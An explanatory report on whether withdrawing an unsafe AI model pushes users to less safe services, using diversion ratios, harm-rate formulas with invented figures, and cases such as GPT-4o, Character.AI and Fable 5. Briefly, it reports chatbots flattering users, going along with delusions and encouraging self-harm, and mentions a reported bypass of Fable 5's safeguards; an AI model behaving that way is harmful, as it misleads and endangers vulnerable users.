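# When withdrawing an unsafe AI model sends its users to less safe providers

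## What a safety withdrawal is and where users can go afterwards

An AI model is a trained program that turns a user's prompt into text, images or actions. Its provider is the company that runs it for the public. Providers test their models before release, but some harms appear only once large numbers of people use the models. For example, a chatbot may go along with a user's delusions or encourage a teenager who talks about self-harm. The provider then has to decide whether to withdraw the model, and whether to do so for all users or only some.

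Withdrawing an unsafe AI model stops the harm people were suffering on it. Many users will accept the replacement on offer or lose interest, but some may move to a similar service with weaker safeguards (the filters, refusals, age checks and monitoring a provider uses to limit harm). Displacement is the harm that continues or grows elsewhere because users moved there. If enough users move to a bad enough service, the withdrawal could do more harm than it prevents.

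### Forms of withdrawal

A safety withdrawal ends or restricts access to a released model because the model causes or may cause harm. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide for developers whose models turn out to be dangerous after release, sorts the possible measures into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often users can query the model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on its uses, and shutdown. A developer can combine them, for instance by cutting off the general public while approved customers keep access.

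Some of these measures push hardly anyone out. A cap on prompts per hour slows people down but leaves them with the model. Displacement becomes a serious possibility with four forms of withdrawal:

- Full shutdown, in which everyone loses the model. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June 2026, and the US government lifted the export controls behind Fable 5's suspension 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).
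- Exclusion of one group. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT users in Italy for about a month in spring 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, set 25 November 2025 as the date from which under-18s could no longer chat with them, as BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* reported.
- Removal of one function. The companion app Replika dropped erotic role-play in February 2023, and in January 2026 X announced that its chatbot Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.
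- Removal from the provider's own app while outside developers keep access. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in this way on 13 February 2026. Google had done something similar with its Gemma model in autumn 2025, taking it out of the AI Studio website but, as VentureBeat reported, leaving it open to developers.

The categories overlap in practice. Teenagers on Character.AI lost open-ended chat but could still make videos with their characters. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the Fable 5 order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic nevertheless shut the model down for everyone in order to comply, which sent a much larger group looking for alternatives.

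The EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" differently. In *Article 3*, it means stopping an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" covers disabling a system that users already have. Most safety withdrawals are closer to the Act's recall. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

### Why an unreleased model is a different case

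A company can also decide before launch that a model is too risky to release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, when nobody outside the company relied on it, so no users had to switch. People who would have liked such a model may well use a competitor's, but they have no habits, saved conversations or software to carry over.

How long a model has been in service matters for the same reason. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues noted that neither had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it, and they worried that companies would become less willing to pull models as that dependence grew. GPT-4o, by contrast, was retired from ChatGPT 641 days after its release and was the default model for 451 of those days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu,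 2026). In that time, a service can gain attached users, the minority who depend on a model emotionally or practically and will make an effort to replace it.

### What a provider can take back

The reach of a withdrawal depends on where the model runs. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training produces. With a closed model, the weights stay on machines the provider controls. Ordinary users access the model through a website or an app, and the provider can end that access at any time.

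Many closed models can also be used through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send prompts and receive answers. The weights stay with the provider, but the other company can build its own app on the model, with its own age checks (or none) and its own instructions for how the model should behave. The provider can shut off API access too, but this breaks other companies' products, so API access often stays open for longer.

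GPT-4o went through this sequence. When OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that a "small but determined rush" to third-party apps might follow, because the API still carried the model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days. Fortune (2026) reported that by the second removal, in February 2026, some users were setting up their own versions through the API, but it did not say how many. Wu found that the API version matching the one in ChatGPT disappeared on 17 February 2026, leaving a snapshot from November 2024 as the most recent. OpenAI plans to retire that snapshot on 14 January 2027, though it says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model is shut down.

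The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone can download and run them. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said in a 2024 report that the developer of such a model can neither rescind access nor moderate use. Hosting sites can take a file down, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that has no central operator to shut it off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observed in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for everybody at once, while a fix to an open-weight model helps only if the people running the model adopt it. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind that framework, develops open-weight models itself.

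Not every displaced user can run an open-weight model. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguished availability from accessibility. A model may be free to download but useless to someone who lacks the hardware, interface or skill to run it. The largest models need a data centre, and the NTIA considered takedown requests more promising against those than against small ones. A teenager who has lost a companion chatbot would probably use an open-weight model through an app that somebody else has built.

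### The destinations

A destination is whatever a user turns to after a withdrawal. The seven main kinds differ in who, if anyone, is responsible for safeguards.

- A successor, the model that the same provider offers in place of the old one. Providers often make this move on the user's behalf. ChatGPT switched old GPT-4o conversations to newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. When Fable 5 went dark, the error message that Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded from the API told developers to use another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8.
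- A rival, meaning a comparable model from another provider. It may be safer than the withdrawn model or less safe.
- A wrapper service, a third-party app that sells access to another company's model through its API. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT users fear GPT-4o will soon be removed* directed readers to one such platform, Poe. A user can end up here with the very model that the provider took out of its own app.
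- An open-weight model, run at home or on rented machines, where the user decides which safeguards to keep.
- An illicit service, which breaks the law or its supplier's terms in order to sell what mainstream providers refuse. Safeguards are bad for its business.
- An activity without AI: a web search, a forum, a friend, a doctor. These carry risks and benefits of their own.
- Stopping. The user drops the activity altogether, and whatever harm came from it ends.

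Any service on this list can be an imitator, meaning a service that offers what the provider withdrew, or something close to it, usually with weaker safeguards. For example, a wrapper, an open-weight app and an illicit site could all be imitators of the same withdrawn product.

Users may move to more than one provider, and some already use several at once, a practice known as multihoming. Someone who pays for two chatbots and loses one may simply use the other more, which is hard to detect because no new account appears. Switching is easier to trace in software. *When the Model Retires* (2026) tracked which new models open-source applications adopted, using the notes that programmers attach to code changes, but no comparable record exists for private conversations.

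### Mixed motives

A safety withdrawal is defined by its reason, which is harm, but companies rarely act for only one reason. OpenAI (2026) attributed the end of GPT-4o to improvements in its successors and to low demand, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day, and did not list harm as a reason. Yet OpenAI had repeatedly responded to safety concerns about GPT-4o, as Wu traced in detail. The company rolled back an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. It later presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an advantage of GPT-5 over GPT-4o, and by September 2025 ChatGPT could switch an emotional conversation to a different model whatever the user had selected. Outsiders can only guess how much these concerns influenced the final decision.

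A short notice period is weak evidence that a model was withdrawn for safety reasons. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. It gave three months' notice for the remaining GPT-4o versions, but it gave the same notice for GPT-4.1 on the same day, and it lists no reason for either in its schedule.

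Other cases involved outside pressure. Character.AI cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents while families were suing it. The head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, told BBC News that the company seemed to be acting before regulators could force it to. Google said it removed Gemma from AI Studio "to prevent confusion", after a US senator complained that the model had invented defamatory stories about her.

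Anthropic, the provider of Fable 5, did not want to withdraw the model. The US government ordered the suspension on national security grounds, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the basis for the order. The company believed officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion was right, the suspension could prevent little harm.

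Users who lose a model have the same alternatives whatever the reason for its withdrawal. Where they go depends less on the motive than on the timing, though the motive often determines the timing. If a provider waits until only 0.1% of users remain, those users probably include a high proportion who are attached to the model and few casual ones. An order that takes effect the same evening affects everyone who uses the model. Figures from late withdrawals therefore need adjusting before they are applied to immediate ones.

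### What people expect to happen

Observers were divided over the Character.AI decision from the first day. Nomisha Kurian, an AI safety researcher, called it "a sensible move" that would help separate creative play from more personal and emotionally sensitive exchanges. Matt Navarra, a social media commentator, thought the hard part would be keeping teenagers interested enough that they did not leave for less safe alternatives. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the move, but that there were questions about how the age checks would work.

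The argument for expecting harm to fall is that few users will look for a replacement that reproduces the harmful behaviour. Most people on a general chatbot never wanted that behaviour and came across it only because it was built into something they already used. Some of those who do look for a replacement will give up at each extra step, such as a new account, a payment or an installation.

Those who expect harm to move to other providers argue that demand remains after a withdrawal. Someone who wants companionship, or a sexual image of a classmate, still wants it and can find another supplier by searching online. O'Brien and colleagues thought a full shutdown was more likely than a targeted restriction to send customers to competitors, and they feared that careful companies would lose business to careless ones.

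A third position is that each description is right about some products, and that we can tell which applies by measuring how many users leave, where they go and how often people come to harm there. This seems the most defensible position, but it requires more than counting departures. A provider could lose half its users to rivals and still reduce total harm if the rivals are safer than the model it withdrew. Losing only 2% could increase total harm if the replacement is barely safer than the old model and those few users move to a much more dangerous one.

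## Calculating whether a withdrawal reduces total harm

The calculation needs the share of users who go to each destination and how often they come to harm there. Competition economists call this share the diversion ratio.

### The diversion ratio

Before competition authorities let two firms merge, they assess how closely the firms' products compete. Suppose the price of one product rises and 1,000 customers stop buying it. If 300 of them buy a particular rival instead, the diversion ratio to that rival is 300/1,000, or 30%. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) describes it as the ratio of switchers to leavers. Some leavers buy nothing, an option economists call the outside good. When the outside good is included, a product's diversion ratios add up to 100%.

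A small price rise mostly drives out customers who care about price, while a withdrawal drives out everyone. Conlon and Mortimer assume that each customer's ranking of substitutes stays the same whatever happens to the original product, but the two groups can choose substitutes in different proportions. In a model Conlon and Mortimer fitted to US car sales, about 20% of the buyers who gave up a car over a small price rise bought no car at all, compared with about 15% when the car was removed from the market.

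A provider should be careful with figures on past cancellations, because users who left over a price rise or an irritating age check may have gone to different places from those the whole user base would choose after a shutdown. Asking all current users what they would do if the model were gone is more useful. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority asks shoppers a similar question about a store closing, partly because it is hard to find enough people who would switch over a price rise.

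Another method is to remove the product and record what customers buy instead. In a field experiment, Conlon and Mortimer removed six top-selling products from vending machines, singly or in pairs, and found significant diversion to the remaining products. Someone who loses an AI model has many more alternatives than a vending machine customer. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, also found that substitution differed considerably between model releases, so a diversion ratio measured for one model may be wrong for another.

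### The harm formula and the break-even share

A service's harm rate is the number of harmful events per 1,000 users per year. What counts as an event depends on the harm in question, for example a psychiatric emergency or a case of self-harm, but the definition has to be the same for every destination. The harm rate after a withdrawal is then a weighted sum:

harm rate after = (share going to A × harm rate at A) + (share going to B × harm rate at B) + … and so on for every destination.

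People who stop the activity altogether add zero to the sum. If the sum is lower than the old model's harm rate, the withdrawal reduces harm among the people who used that model.

The old rate should be the rate that would have applied if the model had stayed available. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) calls this the baseline in its guidelines for economic analysis and defines it as the best assessment of how the world would develop without the measure. If the provider was about to fix half the problem, the baseline is the rate after the fix. Users who would have moved to a riskier service anyway do not count against the withdrawal. The EPA also tells its analysts to count the hazards of whatever replaces a banned product.

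After a partial withdrawal, some users may keep using the old model. If the withdrawal is an age limit, for example, some teenagers will get past it, and the old harm rate will still apply to them. The EPA recommends calculating the result for full compliance and then for any lower level that the evidence supports. For a 2008 rule on renovation work involving lead paint, it assumed that 75% of the industry would comply.

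In the simplest case, some users move to one other harmful service and the rest stop. Total harm stays the same if the share who move, multiplied by the new service's harm rate, equals the old service's harm rate. The break-even share is therefore h(old)/h(new), where h is the harm rate. If the new service is twice as harmful as the old one, the withdrawal reduces harm as long as fewer than half the users move. If the new service is safer, the break-even share is above 100%, so the withdrawal reduces harm even if every user moves.

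A similar calculation applies to restrictions on flavoured e-cigarettes in the United States. *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2026) linked local and state policies to retail sales from January 2018 to March 2023. For each small e-cigarette pod that went unsold because of the restrictions, people bought 11 to 15 extra cigarettes. On those figures, the restrictions reduce harm only if one pod does more damage than 11 to 15 cigarettes. Cigarettes are the more harmful product, and the paper concludes that the extra smoking may offset the health benefits. Here, a measured shift in sales towards a more harmful product undermined a restriction, although sales figures cannot show how many people switched.

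### A first example, with invented figures

Suppose a chatbot has a harm rate of 10 per 1,000 users per year. Its provider withdraws it and offers a successor with a rate of 4. An imitator with weaker safeguards has a rate of 25. These figures are invented, as are those in the second example below.

After the withdrawal, 70% of users switch to the successor, 10% go to the imitator and 20% stop. The new rate is 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.3. Harm falls by almost half, even though 10% of users now use a service two and a half times as dangerous as the old one.

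If 20% of users still stop and a share s of all users goes to the imitator, the remaining 0.8 − s goes to the successor. The two rates are equal when 4 × (0.8 − s) + 25 × s = 10, which gives a break-even share of s = 6.8/21, or about 32%. The imitator could therefore attract three times as many users as in the example before the withdrawal caused net harm.

The break-even share does not depend much on how many people stop. It is about 29% if nobody stops, and 40% if everyone who avoids the imitator stops. This is useful because the stopping share is hard to estimate. When Conlon and Mortimer dropped differences in price sensitivity from their model of car purchases, the estimated share of leavers who bought no car rose from about 20% to about 89%. In this example, with the imitator's share held at 10%, the harm rate after withdrawal would be 6.1 if nobody stopped and about 2.5 if 89% did,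 both well below the rate of 10 before withdrawal.

If the withdrawal were an age limit and a quarter of the excluded group got around it, the rate for that group would fall from 10 to about 6.5, a smaller improvement than if nobody got around it.

### Why an average can give the wrong answer

The first example treats all users alike, but the users at greatest risk may also be the most determined to find a replacement. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compares AI misuse with film and music piracy, where obstacles send casual users to legitimate services while determined users still find what they want. If the determined users are also the ones who come to harm, the share of all users who move is a poor guide to the share of harm that moves with them.

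In a hypothetical example, a model has 95,000 casual users, with a harm rate of 2 per 1,000, and 5,000 attached users, with a harm rate of 160 per 1,000. For both groups, the successor has 0.4 times the old model's harm rate and the imitator has 2.5 times the old model's rate. After the withdrawal, 2.5% of casual users and 50% of attached users switch to the imitator, and everyone else switches to the successor.

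| Group | Users | Events per year before | Users who move to the imitator | Events per year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 95,000 | 190 | 2,375 | 86 |
| Attached | 5,000 | 800 | 2,500 | 1,160 |
| Total | 100,000 | 990 | 4,875 | 1,246 |

Harmful events rise by about a quarter, even though only 4.9% of users move to the imitator. A calculation using only averages would predict that they fall by about half. The average harm rate before the withdrawal is 9.9 per 1,000. With 4.9% of users at 2.5 times that rate and the rest at 0.4 times, the formula gives about 497 events.

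The averaged calculation fails because it weights all users equally, although attached users make up 5% of the total and suffer 81% of the harm. If each user is weighted by their risk on the old model, the share moving to the imitator is about 41%, well above the break-even share of 29% for these harm rates. Using this weighted share in the formula gives the correct result, 1,246. Where risk varies widely between users, the useful figure is therefore the proportion of existing harm that falls on people who will move to a less safe provider.

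If the casual users behaved as before, the result would reverse if fewer than about 35% of attached users chose the imitator, rather than 50%. That difference is 750 people out of 100,000, which a provider could easily miss in its overall figures.

### Existing and future users

So far the sum covers only people who were using the model when it was withdrawn. It should also include people who would have started using it later. They have no attachment to the model, and most will never look for a copy. The EPA's most inclusive rule on whose gains and losses to count covers everyone a policy may affect, regardless of where or when they live.

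Suppose the model in the second example would have gained 30,000 new users a year, with the same mix of 95% who would be casual users and 5% who would become attached. On the old model, each year's newcomers would suffer 297 harmful events a year. After the withdrawal, 2% of each group find the imitator and the rest use the successor, so the figure falls to about 131. The withdrawal therefore prevents about 166 events a year for each yearly cohort.

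Existing users suffer 256 more events a year because of the withdrawal. In year one, one cohort of newcomers offsets 166 of these, so the total is about 90 events higher than it would have been without the withdrawal. In year two there are two cohorts, and the total is about 75 lower. Over both years combined, the total is still about 15 events higher, but the withdrawal produces a net reduction during year three.

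This calculation assumes that nobody leaves any of the services, that harm rates stay constant, and that each cohort is present for its whole first year. If newcomers arrived evenly through the year, year two would still be about 7 events worse, and the yearly improvement would begin in year three. Departures could reduce the extra harm, if existing users leave the imitator, or reduce the saving, if newcomers would soon have stopped using the old model anyway.

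The 2% could also change over time. In *A Dynamic Model of the Opioid Drug Epidemic with Implications for Policy*, Homer and Wakeland (2020) modeled changes of this kind in illegal drug use. (Law firms helped fund an early version of the project.) They divided users into six groups by which drugs they took and whether they were addicted, then estimated how many people started, switched, quit and died each year. These numbers affect one another. Plentiful street supply attracts new users, whose demand then makes the drug scarcer. An imitator might instead become easier to find as it grows, since a service that gains 5,000 customers can afford to advertise. In the chatbot example, though, the share of newcomers who find the imitator would have to rise from 2% to about 29% before the withdrawal stopped reducing total harm.

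Future users matter most to the calculation when a model is withdrawn early. A late withdrawal, such as the final removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, prevents little harm to future users because few of them would have used the old model anyway. Its effect on total harm depends mainly on existing users.

### What the sum leaves out

A count of harmful events leaves out the good the model did. People may have used the withdrawn model for work, study or company, and the successor may serve them less well. In the first example, the withdrawal prevents 4.7 events per 1,000 users per year, or one for every 213 users. The withdrawal is worthwhile only if preventing one event matters more than a year of lost benefits for 213 people. Preventing a suicide almost certainly does, but the lost benefits could easily matter more than preventing a rude reply.

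Conlon and Mortimer give one way to estimate such losses. In a standard model of consumer choice, having a product available is worth −ln(1 − s) to a person who chooses it with probability s. Someone who would choose the AI model 5% of the time loses about 0.05 units of value when it is withdrawn, and someone who would choose it 95% of the time loses about 3, nearly 60 times as much. The attached users therefore bear most of the loss on this measure, as well as most of the harm.

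This method treats whatever people choose as good for them, which is a problem because a person who has developed a delusion while talking to a chatbot may want to keep the chatbot more than any other user does. But it would be wrong to dismiss the preferences of every attached user, since many may be getting real help or enjoyment. It seems best to report the lost benefits separately from the harm, and to show whether the conclusion changes when the attached users' benefits are left out.

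Losing the model can also harm users directly. Wu describes a 2024 study by Banks of the closure of Soulmate AI, a companion app, in which some users saw the loss as a technical disappearance and others as the death of a person. Such distress affects even users who switch to a safer service or stop using one altogether. It comes mostly at the time of withdrawal, so it belongs in the calculation as a one-time harm rather than as part of a yearly rate. If the shutdown in the first example caused five serious crises per 1,000 users, those crises would cancel out the first year's entire reduction in harm.

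Some harm falls on people who never used the model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* concerns sexual images and videos made without the consent of the person shown, and one user can make them of many people. The formula still works if the harm rate counts victims per 1,000 users, but data about the users' own wellbeing won't include this harm. An imitator that grows after a withdrawal may also attract people who never used the original, and any harm they cause or suffer there adds to the harm caused by the withdrawal.

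People may also use the new service more or less than the old one. If harm rises with use, someone who goes from one hour a day with the old model to three hours a day with an imitator faces more risk than the imitator's average rate implies. Where such changes are likely, harm per hour of use is a better measure than harm per user, as long as the hours are known for each destination.

The examples also assume that everyone moves immediately. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of decisions about releasing open-weight models, models the speed of substitution separately. In one case, defenders put a model to use at a rate of 0.5 a year while adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 4 a year, and the defenders' chance of success within a year is about 11%. The paper deals with models that are not yet public, but speed matters for withdrawals too. If the users who choose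 the imitator in the second example took three months to find it and used nothing in the meantime, the first-year total for existing users would be about 993 events, almost the same as the 990 expected without a withdrawal.

### Which inputs matter most

Few of these quantities will be known precisely. The EPA advises analysts to focus on the effects that most influence the result and to describe whatever they could not measure. The table below shows how much each input affects the result for the existing users in the second example. Each row gives the results when one input is multiplied by 0.5 and by 1.5 while the others stay fixed. A plus sign means more harmful events per year than if the model had stayed available. The original result is +256.

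| Input | Original value | Result at half | Result at one and a half times | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator's harm rate, relative to the old model | 2.5 | −250 | +762 | 1.87 |
| Share of attached users who choose the imitator | 50% | −164 | +676 | 35% |
| Number of attached users, out of 100,000 | 5,000 | +73 | +439 | about 1,500 |
| Successor's harm rate, relative to the old model | 0.4 | +139 | +373 | none |
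| Share of casual users who choose the imitator | 2.5% | +251 | +261 | none |

The imitator's harm rate affects the result most, closely followed by the share of attached users who switch to it. Only these two inputs can reverse the result within the range shown. A safer successor would help, but even a completely harmless one would leave about 1,012 events a year, because the harm at the imitator alone exceeds the original total. In this example, a successor that attached users accepted would do more good than a slightly safer one they rejected.

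The casual users' share makes almost no difference, although they are 95% of the user base. Total departures are probably the easiest figure for a provider to collect, but in a case like this they would mostly reflect the behaviour of people at little risk. A small survey of attached users would be more informative.

Errors in the two main inputs can also offset each other. If only 25% of attached users chose the imitator but the imitator's harm rate was 3.75 times that of the old model, the withdrawal would still cause about 92 extra events a year among existing users. A provider that had measured only the attached users' choices would have expected 164 fewer events.

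## Estimating where users of general assistants and coding tools go

The harm formula requires the share of users who go to each destination. General assistants and coding tools are a good place to start estimating these shares, because programmers publish much of their work and some marketplaces publish their traffic. Researchers can observe what people do when a service suddenly disappears, follow usage records as models come and go, or ask people what they would do, though each method has its own bias.

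### Interruptions, usage records and stated choices

A forced interruption, such as an outage or a government order, comes closest to a withdrawal. It affects all users at once, for reasons unrelated to any of them, so the researcher does not have to separate people who wanted to leave from people who had to. The main bias comes from the length of the interruption. People who expect the service back tomorrow have little reason to open an account elsewhere or learn a new tool, so a short interruption tends to understate permanent switching. It can also overstate the use of stopgaps, such as a game that someone plays for an evening but would never treat as a replacement.

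Usage records show real choices over months or years, but they also reflect other events in the same period, such as a rival's launch or a price cut. They rarely follow one person from one service to another, so if one company's share of traffic falls by three points while a competitor's rises by three, the same people may have moved, or one group may have cut back while a different group arrived. Many records also miss people who stop using these tools altogether, which makes every remaining destination look more popular than it is.

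Before withdrawing a model, a provider can ask the users it is worried about what they would use instead. But people predict their own behaviour badly, and some answer in protest. Reddit's shutdown of third-party apps on 1 July 2023 gives an idea of the size of the error. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) found that 22% of the people who used those apps left Reddit permanently, compared with 45% of those who had openly threatened to leave. The threats did help predict departures, since the people who made them left at about twice the average rate, but taking them at face value would have more than doubled the estimate of departures in that group. Threats made during a public protest differ from survey answers, so a provider can't use 45% as a correction factor elsewhere.

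### Meta's outage as a model for an interruption study

On 4 October 2021 a faulty maintenance command took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. In a chapter of *User Behavior in Digital Markets* written with Dominik Rehse, Valet (2026) measured what people did instead. The data came from 11,864 people in the United States and 2,420 in Spain whom market research companies were paying to run software that recorded every app they opened and every web address they visited.

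For each person, the researchers added up the minutes spent on each service in six-hour blocks, one of which coincided with the outage. They compared that block with the same hours and weekday in the surrounding weeks. The substitution rate is the extra minutes spent on another service divided by the minutes lost on Meta, which makes it a diversion ratio measured in time rather than customers. If people spend 20 fewer minutes on Meta and 10 more on YouTube, the rate is 0.5.

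In Spain, each minute lost on Meta led to about 0.11 extra minutes on other social media and 0.12 on other messaging services, while total time on the device fell by 0.37 minutes. In the United States, other social media gained 0.07 minutes and messaging 0.06, but total device time fell by 1.3 minutes, more than the loss on Meta. Valet's explanation is that Meta's notifications draw people to their phones, where they then do other things. Dividing Meta's users among its rivals by market share would have missed these effects.

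Americans hardly moved to other services in the first half of the six-hour outage. In the second half, about 41% of the lost time went to the other services that the researchers tracked by name. The six-hour average is therefore probably lower than the share would have been after a day or a week.

Nearly all the movement came from people who already used more than one service. In the US, people who had used another social media service in the previous four weeks shifted about 0.08 minutes to other services for each minute lost, compared with 0.005 among everyone else. The gap was wider in Spain.

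Some of the change lasted. Over the next four weeks, Meta's share of device time fell by 2.6 percentage points more among the heaviest third of American users than among the lightest third, and by 2.9 points more in Spain. The gap was still growing in week four. Valet thinks the outage was the main cause. The whistleblower Frances Haugen's testimony to the US Senate about Meta the day after the outage might have put people off, but the effect was about as large in Spain as in the US, and it was no larger among people who read a lot of news.

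The rates should not be applied to AI. Switching should be easier for chatbot users, who can leave alone, than for WhatsApp users, who need their friends to move too. But Meta's services all failed together, while an AI provider that withdraws one model usually leaves others running. The method does apply to AI. It measures time rather than accounts, includes the time people spend off their devices, and separates people who already used an alternative from those who did not.

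### What developers do when a provider retires a model

Hyungjin Lukas Kim's *When the Model Retires* follows several thousand replacements of one AI model by another. Developers who use a model through its API usually write its name into their code and have to change it when the provider shuts the model down. Kim searched the notes on code changes made from 2024 to 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub, looking for the names of models and interfaces that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had scheduled for retirement. He matched 5,139 changes to official announcements. Of these, 3,933 concerned products that had already been retired, and the notes on 2,236 of those named the new model.

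Developers moved to a different provider in only 8% of the changes with a named destination. In 68% to 74%, they stayed with the provider that had retired the model, typically taking the successor it recommended. In another 16%, they added a second provider and kept the first. Developers whose notes described a breakdown were no more likely to leave than the others (7% in both groups).

Two people checked a sample of 300 matched changes by hand and judged that only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. The rest were mostly updates to lists of models and other routine maintenance. These false matches do not seem to have distorted the main result, because the share that changed provider was also 8% among the 112 hand-checked moves that named a destination.

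A more serious gap is that the data miss developers who gave up on a project, because they left no change to find. The 8% is therefore a share of the developers who replaced the model, not of all those who lost it. In diversion ratio terms, the figure omits the outside good, which here means giving up on the project instead of switching to another model.

Kim also found that moves were less likely to come after the shutdown date when providers had given more notice. Overall, about 82% of genuine moves came late. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a programming interface that had a full year's notice. In a statistical model of all the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements, a notice period about 2.7 times as long cut the odds of a late move by roughly three quarters.

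Individual retirements fit this pattern less closely. Users of a preview version of GPT-4 that could read images had 183 days' notice, but 97% of the moves away from it still came late. Replacing the Assistants API required developers to rewrite code rather than just change a model name, which may have pushed them to plan ahead regardless of the notice period.

Developers who missed the deadline were slow to update their code. Only 27% of the late changes came within a month of the shutdown, and 55% within three months. Some of these applications were no longer in active use, but about 40% of the genuine late moves repaired something people relied on. This delay matters for safety withdrawals, which may come with a few hours' notice. When an application fails, its users may look for another one, although many never knew which model it ran on. Records of code changes cannot show where those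 users go.

Short notice may even keep developers with their provider. Among those who moved before the shutdown, 13% changed provider, compared with 7% of those who moved afterwards. Kim treats the two rates as the same, but a six-point gap looks too large to be chance in a sample of more than 2,000. Developers with more time may compare several providers, while those repairing a broken application take the nearest model that works. But the early changes also contained more false matches, so the difference could be an artefact.

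All of these were routine retirements, not emergency withdrawals. The successors were usually more capable, and the people choosing were developers rather than consumers. Consumers probably stay with their provider even more often, because an app can switch them to the successor without asking, whereas developers have to make the change themselves.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The Fable 5 suspension is closer to a safety withdrawal, since everyone lost the model within hours. Anthropic had released it on 9 June 2026, three days before the order, and restored access on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days. The paper is mainly about productivity, but its data also show which models they used instead.

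Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can label a developer's work with the name of the model used. Hua collected these labels from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the group's Claude-labelled pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, the model that Anthropic's error message recommended.

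These percentages cannot show whether developers left Claude, because a developer who switched to a competitor's tool would produce no more Claude labels and would drop out of the calculation. In an appendix, Hua therefore counted all the pull requests the group opened, with or without a label. During the suspension, 253 of the developers opened at least one pull request, but only 84 opened one with a Claude label.

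The figures from before the launch suggest that there was no mass departure. The labelled share of the group's pull requests fell from 16.5% in the three launch days to 6.7% during the suspension, but it had also been 6.7% before the launch. The earlier period is the fairer baseline because Hua selected developers who had labelled their work during the launch days, so the figure for those days was bound to be high. The developers also kept working, opening an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the launch.

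A large move away from Claude should have pushed the labelled share below its earlier level. A modest move could have gone undetected, because 93% of pull requests had no label and nobody knows which tool, if any, produced them.

After access returned, only 26.9% of the group's labelled pull requests named Fable 5. This low share may not reflect a lasting switch to Opus 4.8, like the one some heavy Facebook users made to TikTok. Anthropic let subscribers use at most half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and it released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June. About a third of the labelled pull requests also named no model, mostly because one developer used a custom label. Excluding those, Fable 5's share rises to about 41%.

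The developers may also have had little reason to return. Hua used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in pull request acceptance among the 297 developers with the change among 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Almost all of the developers were approving their own work, so this is a weak test of quality, but it does suggest that they found the older model good enough for what they were doing.

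Three days is too short for most people to become attached to a model. Opus 4.8 had been available since 28 May, so many of the group were probably returning to a model they had used the week before. The case shows what happens when a provider withdraws a new model while a familiar one is still available.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models from different companies through one account. It publishes how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each model handles. A 2026 blog post, *Quantitative Analysis*, used this traffic to argue that rivals, above all the GLM models from the Chinese developer Z.AI, had taken Anthropic's customers during the suspension. The table gives the post's weekly figures, with a recalculated share for GLM in the last column.

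| Week in June 2026 | All traffic, trillions of tokens | Anthropic | GLM, as published | GLM, from the daily figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | about 2% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | about 1% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | about 8% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | about 7% |

The zeros published for GLM conflict with the post's own daily data, which show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. The later percentages match the traffic of the new GLM-5.2 alone, so the weekly table probably left out GLM-5.1. With both models included, GLM's traffic still grew a great deal, but it didn't start at zero.

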